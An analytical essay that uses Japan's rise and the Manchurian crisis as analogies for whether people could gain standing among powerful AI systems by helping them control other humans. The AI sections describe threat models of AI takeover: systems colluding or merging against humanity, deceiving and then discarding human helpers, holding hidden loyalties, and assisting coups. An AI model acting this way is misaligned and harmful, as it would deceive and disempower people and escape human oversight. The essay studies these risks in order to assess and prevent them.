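On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force that guarded the railway in southern Manchuria, set off an explosion on the line near Mukden and blamed Chinese soldiers. They had not consulted the cabinet. Within five months the army controlled most of Manchuria, and in March 1932 it set up a nominally independent state there called Manchukuo.

China appealed to the League. In January 1932 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of state, announced that the United States would not recognise changes made in violation of the Kellogg-Briand Pact, a 1928 treaty in which Japan and many other states had renounced war. A League commission under the British peer Lord Lytton concluded that the Japanese army had not acted in legitimate self-defence and that Manchukuo did not come from a genuine independence movement. On 24 February 1933 the League Assembly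 adopted a report along these lines by 42 votes to 1, with Japan voting against and Siam abstaining. The Japanese delegation walked out, and in March Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

Japan had used similar methods in Korea in 1905, when it left the emperor and cabinet in place but took control of the country, and the powers closed their legations in Seoul. One explanation for the different response this time is that the rules had changed. Japan had since signed the League Covenant, the treaty on China and the Kellogg-Briand Pact, all of which counted against its army's actions. China was also in a stronger diplomatic position than Korea had been. Korean envoys could not get into the 1907 conference at The Hague, but China was a member of the League and had won a seat on its Council four days before the explosion. The League's smaller members pressed hardest for condemnation.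 Most had nothing at stake in Manchuria, but they relied on the same promises to protect their own borders.

Conquest was subject to some rules even before 1919. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) shows that European states took no established colonies from one another between 1815 and 1914, even while conquering much of the rest of the world. They reserved this protection for nations they considered civilized, much as Suzuki describes. On this account, the League extended it to more states, including China. Nobody at Geneva asked Japan to give up Korea or Taiwan, or Britain to give up India.

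The other explanation is that the powers' interests had changed. In 1905 Britain needed Japanese troops in case Russia attacked India, and Roosevelt was willing to see Japan balance Russia in East Asia. By 1931 the Anglo-Japanese alliance had ended. Dickinson notes that Japanese planners had named the United States as their main potential enemy in 1923, and American planners had long been preparing for a war with Japan. Neither Britain nor the United States had much to gain from a larger Japanese empire.

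The powers' interests explain their actions better than they explain their statements. No government imposed economic sanctions over Manchuria, where Western investments were small. When Japanese forces attacked Chinese districts of Shanghai in January 1932, Britain and the United States sent ships and troops and helped arrange a ceasefire, because their own businesses and citizens were there. The Triple Intervention had also shown that Japan could lose a conquest under the old rules if it alarmed enough powers.

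Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 helps separate the two readings. Ethiopia had joined the League in 1923, and League members imposed sanctions on Italy that excluded oil. They had acted more firmly against a European state than against Japan, so hostility to Japan or to Asians cannot account for the whole response over Manchuria. But the League dropped the sanctions in 1936 after Italy had won, and Britain recognised the conquest in 1938 in the hope of better relations with Rome. The new rules gave governments a reason to condemn an invasion, but each government's interests largely determined what it did. Both the rules and the main powers' interests had favoured Japan in 1905, but neither did in 1933.

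Some Japanese blamed the West's earlier refusal to treat them as equals. In February 1933 Konoe Fumimaro, a prince and future prime minister who had been at the Paris Peace Conference as a young man, wrote that the conference had failed to recognise how irrational it was to discriminate by skin colour. Shimazu sees the insecurity behind Japan's racial equality proposal as important for understanding why Japan left the League. *The Status of Status in World Politics* (MacDonald and Parent, 2021) describes a related argument by Michelle Murray that refusing to recognise rising powers' claims is the main cause of spiralling conflict.

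The dates only partly support this. Japan stayed in the League for more than thirteen years after the rebuff of 1919, withdrew from Shandong and Siberia, and signed treaties limiting its navy. Its governments followed a fairly restrained policy in China for several years after the American Act of 1924. A similarly long delay weakens Barnhart's argument about France. The officers at Mukden were also worried about Chinese nationalism, Soviet power and their own government's caution. The earlier insults probably mattered more to how Japanese leaders justified the break with the League and how readily the public accepted it.

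Japan lost its good name and its place in the League of Nations by conquering Manchuria, but other states still treated it as a great power. They kept their embassies in Tokyo and invited Japan to another naval conference in London in 1935. Japan also gained standing with governments that despised the League. Italy recognised Manchukuo in 1937, and Germany did in 1938.

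## Could some people gain standing among AI systems by helping to subordinate others?

Several writers on artificial intelligence have used European empires as an analogy for multipolar AI, in which several powerful AI systems check one another and none dominates. Optimists hope that rival systems would need human allies. Pessimists answer that the European empires were rivals too, and that their rivalry did little for most of the peoples they colonised. Japan doesn't fit easily into either argument, because it began outside the rules that European states kept among themselves and later helped enforce them. If it managed this partly by ruling its neighbours, perhaps some people could gain a secure place among AI systems by helping to control everyone else.

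### Empires as a model for AI

The comparison comes mainly from a 2019 forum comment by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and then founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. He was commenting on a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Dai thought AI systems would coordinate far more easily than people can, for example by merging. If each system had a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the system prefers them, two systems could combine their formulas and then act as one agent.

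Dai used this idea to argue against the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared living among very capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to offer and mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought that people could prosper if the robots used "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they used with people. Dai answered that systems able to merge would not need law to keep the peace, so people could not rely on that law for protection.

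Kokotajlo agreed, writing that Europeans fought one another constantly yet divided up much of Africa, Asia and South America more or less peacefully. He imagined a Native American prophet advising his tribe to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the European balance of power, advice Kokotajlo thought would have been disastrous. He expected AI systems to compete furiously and still exclude people from their deals, as Europeans had often done to their native allies.

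In June 2022 Kokotajlo quoted the comment, identifying it as his own, in *Linkpost*, a thread about a later essay by Hanson, and took the argument further. He argued that even AI systems no better than people at coordinating would have an obvious coalition to form, because humans' goals would differ from those of all the systems. The humans and the other systems might unite against one system. But after its defeat someone else would have to be the next target, and the humans would be less useful as allies each time.

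A sceptic in the thread objected that in none of these cases had people built their own conquerors, whereas AI systems each begin by working for a human owner. Kokotajlo replied by imagining an island, Atlantis, which European explorers reach in 1500. Cliffs protect it from invasion, but its religion forbids the islanders to learn European languages or understand European ideas. They may use European machines without knowing how they work. They hire Europeans as servants, craftsmen and eventually managers, until by 1800 Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo thought the islanders would lose control long before then, even though the Europeans had arrived on the islanders' terms.

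Kokotajlo added the religious laws because historical colonies differed from his prediction about AI. A people facing European guns could in principle learn European science and catch up, but he expects people to be unable to keep up with AI however hard they try. Japan is the best example of a country that did catch up. It followed the imaginary prophet's advice fairly closely, signing treaties and relying on the balance of power, but it also built a fleet. Siam followed the advice without much of a fleet and took decades longer to win legal equality. Korea followed it and lost its independence. Kokotajlo is therefore too sweeping about the prophet, but Japan escaped by catching up, which he thinks people will not be able to do with AI.

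Kokotajlo (2020) acknowledged in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that he was not a historian and that a set of case studies "doesn’t prove anything about AI".

### Tipping the balance

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take a more hopeful view in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one AI system or several will shape the future. In their example, each new system has a ten per cent chance of being aligned, meaning its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, people have a ten per cent chance of a good outcome, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. People might then have influence as members of a coalition, as small states often do, even if most systems are unaligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several systems to one, but they warn that humanity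 could become a "civilian casualty" if the systems kept fighting.

There may never be several systems, however. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the first powerful system attacks its potential rivals as soon as it can. The attack takes time *A* to prepare. The second system starts after a lag *L* and needs time *D* to prepare its defence, so the first system ends up alone if *A* < *L* + *D*. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 per cent. With a lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and the same defence time, a single winner is almost certain. They tentatively argue that attacks will take less time to prepare than defences, and less time than the lag. Either condition would leave one system in charge. That system might still reward a human helper, but the helper would have no rival system to turn to if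 the reward never came.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a 2023 essay, argues against the idea that people could act as kingmakers, even where several AI systems survive. In its story, two industrial nations that hate each other visit a tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers each nation help against the other in return for protection. But the nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe, and they know each other's history. Each works out the tribe's plan and uses the offer as a bargaining chip in other disputes. Eventually one nation makes its enemy a better offer than the tribe could, and the two reach a settlement that leaves the tribe worse off. On this account, the strong exploit the weak together because they can negotiate with one another faster and in more detail, and loyalty plays little part.

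Much the same happened at the 1907 Hague conference. Korea's envoys could not get in, while Japan was bargaining with France and Russia over what each would accept. Japan's experience in 1902 was different because Itō's visit to St Petersburg gave Britain more reason to fear a deal between Japan and Russia. Japan had embassies, telegraph codes and ministers who knew how the other governments thought, so it could play one side against the other, which the tribe could not do.

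A commenter on the essay objected that colonisers mostly raced one another and seldom cooperated, and that the choice of ally mattered. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. That was true for a long time, but the Cherokee also show how such an alliance can end. In 1814 several hundred of them helped Andrew Jackson's army defeat a hostile Creek faction at Horseshoe Bend. The treaty Jackson imposed that summer took land even from Creeks who had fought on his side. In 1830, as president, he signed the law under which the United States drove most of the Cherokee from their homes in 1838.

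Tlaxcala gained more from helping the Spanish conquer Mexico. Its warriors made up a large part of the force that besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, and the Spanish crown let the province keep its own government and gave it privileges that other native communities lacked. The Tlaxcalans had to keep sending envoys to Spain to defend these privileges. They probably gained as much as any helper of a European empire could expect, but they still became Spanish subjects.

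### Why a bargain might not last

Goldstein is less hopeful in his own paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, where he applies a standard model of bargaining between states to a conflict between AI systems and humanity. Two sides, A and B, dispute resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources. War is therefore worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. Those values add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than 1, so some peaceful division is always better for both than war.

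In one of Goldstein's examples, each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, and both should prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4. Wars still happen when the sides disagree about who would win, or when they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. Goldstein thinks both problems would be unusually bad between people and AI, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and partly because they keep growing.

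Growth in power matters most for whether promises are kept. Suppose the AI side's chance of winning a war later rises from 0.5 to 0.9 (an invented figure). War would then be worth 0.72 to the AI side and 0.08 to the humans, so the AI side would have little reason to keep honouring an equal division. People who saw this coming might refuse the division or attack while they still could, and the AI side might strike first because it expected an attack. Goldstein compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a change in the balance of power.

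He also worries that people and AI systems would have no natural way to limit a conflict. Human armies often spare civilians partly because they have civilians of their own to protect. An AI system may have no civilians, cities or territory, so people would have nothing comparable to threaten or spare. Britain and Japan took on the same obligations in their 1902 treaty, and either could hurt the other by breaking them. Korea had no comparable way to hurt Japan, which soon broke its guarantee of Korean independence.

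Goldstein's model covers systems with roughly human-level power. He says it would not apply to parties as unequal as people and the ants they step on. He also treats humanity as one side and does not discuss people who change sides. Those people would face a worse form of the same problem, because a helper usually has to help before receiving most of the reward.

### The argument about human helpers

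The case that some people could gain standing by helping to subordinate others needs four premises:

1. Powerful AI systems recognise one another as parties whose claims and promises count.
2. The rules they keep among themselves need not protect people.
3. Some people can give these systems control over other people.
4. The systems reward those people with lasting standing.

A person with standing would have a say in decisions, not just payment, and could expect the systems to keep their promises even when breaking them would be easier.

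**Would AI systems recognise one another?** European states recognised one another after centuries of exchanging ambassadors and making treaties. In *Linkpost*, Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect AI systems to coordinate at least as well. People are probably far from the best possible coordinators, machines might be able to read one another's code, and human conspirators have overthrown governments without either advantage. However, two systems might fail to agree on how to divide their gains, and a program that can copy itself anywhere could easily break a promise and escape punishment. One commenter on *A Common-Sense Case* pointed out that much software handles a single request and then forgets it, which gives it little opportunity to plot, but developers can choose to build systems that retain information between requests.

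The argument that human helpers could gain standing assumes that AI systems would cooperate with each other only partly, and that this would last. Britain wanted Japan as an ally in 1902 because it feared Russia and France. If the great powers had all agreed about East Asia, none of them would have needed a Japanese fleet. Similarly, AI systems that merged, as Dai imagined, would have no rivals, and so no need for human allies against them. Systems that never cooperated would have no common standing to offer.

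**Would their rules leave people out?** This premise says only that a set of rules can work well for its members while leaving others without protection. It is the premise that the history of empire supports best, because the rules by which European states protected one another's territory in the nineteenth century did not cover the peoples they ranked as uncivilised. The rules could change, though, as they did when Japan, Siam and eventually Ethiopia gained rights that European lawyers had once denied them.

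**Could some people deliver control over others?** Japan is a poor example because it took Korea for itself and did not hand the country to Britain or anyone else. Britain got help against Russia, and accepting Japan's control of Koreans was part of what it gave in return. The Koreans who helped Japan are a closer parallel. The Iljinhoe's members knew their districts and could organise people to withhold taxes from the court, and the premier, Yi Wan-yong, could sign a treaty. People today could give an AI system things it might find hard to get alone, such as physical access to computers, a legal signature, or the obedience of a police force. This premise is plausible, at least while people still hold positions that let them do so.

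The weakest premise is that the reward would last. Kokotajlo expects rival AI systems to recruit human "patsies" at first, often by lying to them, and to dispose of them once the rivalry is over. Japan treated its Korean helpers less brutally. It disbanded the Iljinhoe soon after the annexation, but it made Yi Wan-yong a count and later a marquis. He was one of 76 Koreans to whom it offered peerages in 1910. Helpers can therefore do well as individuals, but these peers had no power to make Japan keep its promises, and Korea was no longer a state that could be party to an agreement.

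### Japan or the Iljinhoe

Japan had its own army, fleet and government. According to the military explanation of its rise, other states treated it well when they needed or feared these. The Iljinhoe had members and local knowledge but depended on Japan for protection. Whether human helpers would be more like Japan or the Iljinhoe depends largely on how easily the AI systems could do without them.

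A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that control over a region is worth 100 a year to a group of AI systems, and that a human helper would provide it for no less than 4. Without the helper, the systems could get the same control for 60 a year, using machines or somebody else, so they would pay the helper up to 60. If the two sides split the difference evenly, the helper gets (60 + 4) ÷ 2 = 32. The reward falls as the helper becomes easier to replace.

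| Yearly cost of replacing the helper | Helper's yearly reward |
|---|---|
| 60 | 32 |
| 20 | 12 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 (the systems replace the helper) |

The value of the control, 100, doesn't affect the reward in any row, so a helper could hand over an entire country and get very little for it if somebody else would have done the same.

A promise alone does not solve the problem. If the systems promised the helper 32 a year forever and a replacement later cost only 6, they would save 26 a year by breaking the promise. The helper would keep the old reward only if able to impose a larger loss on the systems. Japan could do this for a long time. It kept its rank even after Britain let the alliance end, because its navy could still do a great deal of damage.

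Some human helpers might start out in Japan's position. A government that controlled the factories making advanced chips, or much of the electricity supply, could bargain with AI systems on better terms than a lone official could. But its standing would come from the chips and electricity, not from helping to subordinate anyone, and it might bargain better if it kept other people as allies. Its position would weaken once the systems could build and run their own chip factories and power plants. The introduction to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview recorded in September 2025, describes a future in which a few AI systems control robot armies and the information that people see. Such systems would have little need for police chiefs or other people to help them control the population.

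### The nearest evidence

Nobody has observed AI systems grant or deny a group of people standing based on whether the group helps control others. The closest research covers only parts of the argument.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that leaders who seize power have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse, and that AI could replace them. It describes three dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties that survive inspection, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems. The paper makes it more plausible that AI could help a few people subordinate many. In its scenarios, though, people give the orders and AI systems carry them out, so these people do not need standing among the systems.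 The argument that helpers could gain such standing applies only if the systems later stop taking orders. A leader who had already replaced the army and civil service with AI would then have few people left to call on.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to listen to people, even if there is no coup and no AI system plots against anyone. This is close to the falling replacement cost in the example above, but across a whole society, and it would affect helpers as well as everyone else. The paper is a theoretical argument, and it doesn't measure how fast people's influence would fall or whether some groups would keep theirs longer.

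There are experiments on whether AI systems favour the products of other AI systems. Laurito, Davis, Grietzer and colleagues ran one of the best-known sets for *AI–AI bias* (2025). They took consumer products, scientific papers and films that people had already described, and had language models write competing descriptions of the same items. They then asked a model to choose between the two versions without saying who had written them. Because models often favour whichever option comes first, the researchers showed each pair in both orders. They also asked 13 human assistants to choose. When GPT-4 had written the machine version, the models and the people preferred it this often:

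| Items | Models choosing the AI version | People choosing the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

Comparing the models' choices with people's helps separate bias from quality. For papers and films, people also preferred the AI versions, so the models' preference may partly reflect quality. The difference for products is much harder to explain by quality, although 13 people is a small comparison group. The models were also several generations older than today's.

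The result is a preference for a style of writing, which is much weaker than recognising another system as a party to an agreement. It suggests a modern version of the demonstration explanation, in which outsiders win favour by resembling the members. But anyone who asked a language model to write a product description could have gained from this bias without subordinating anybody. The researchers worry that people who cannot afford such help would lose out.

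### Three replies

Whether well-aligned systems would refuse the bargain depends on what "aligned" means. Some people argue that they would refuse, because a system that cared about people in general would not reward one group for controlling another. On Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's assumptions, even a minority of aligned systems could speak up for everyone. But "aligned" can also mean loyal to a particular owner, and a system that faithfully served one ambitious leader would make the leader's victims worse off. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and want outsiders to check the systems for hidden loyalties. These measures would do more to stop the bargain than making each system obey its owner.

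Hanson's answer is to have the same law cover people and AI systems. Goldstein similarly proposes giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, and perhaps citizenship in democratic states, so that they would have more to lose from a war with people. The League of Nations failed to save Ethiopia from Italy, which suggests that the weak need more than a law that covers them. A law is more likely to protect them if the strong also need it for their dealings with one another. This is why Hanson emphasised the same law for everyone, and why Dai's argument about merging would be so damaging if it were right.

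People could also refuse to be divided. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that personal AI assistants could help by finding people with compatible interests, negotiating among them and checking that they keep their agreements. Goldstein proposes making it harder for the AI systems to unite by building them in very different ways and tying each to a human state. Both ideas make sense, though an assistant that negotiates for people could also be a good tool for manipulating them.

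Refusal is hard because the systems may need very few helpers. In the invented example, a lone helper could get 32 because replacing that person would cost the systems 60. If a second person offered to do the same work, the two would undercut each other until the reward was close to 4, the least that either would accept. The systems would face the full cost of doing without people only if everyone refused. In 1910 Japan needed one Korean, the premier, to sign the annexation treaty, and two rival groups of Koreans were already willing to help bring about the union.
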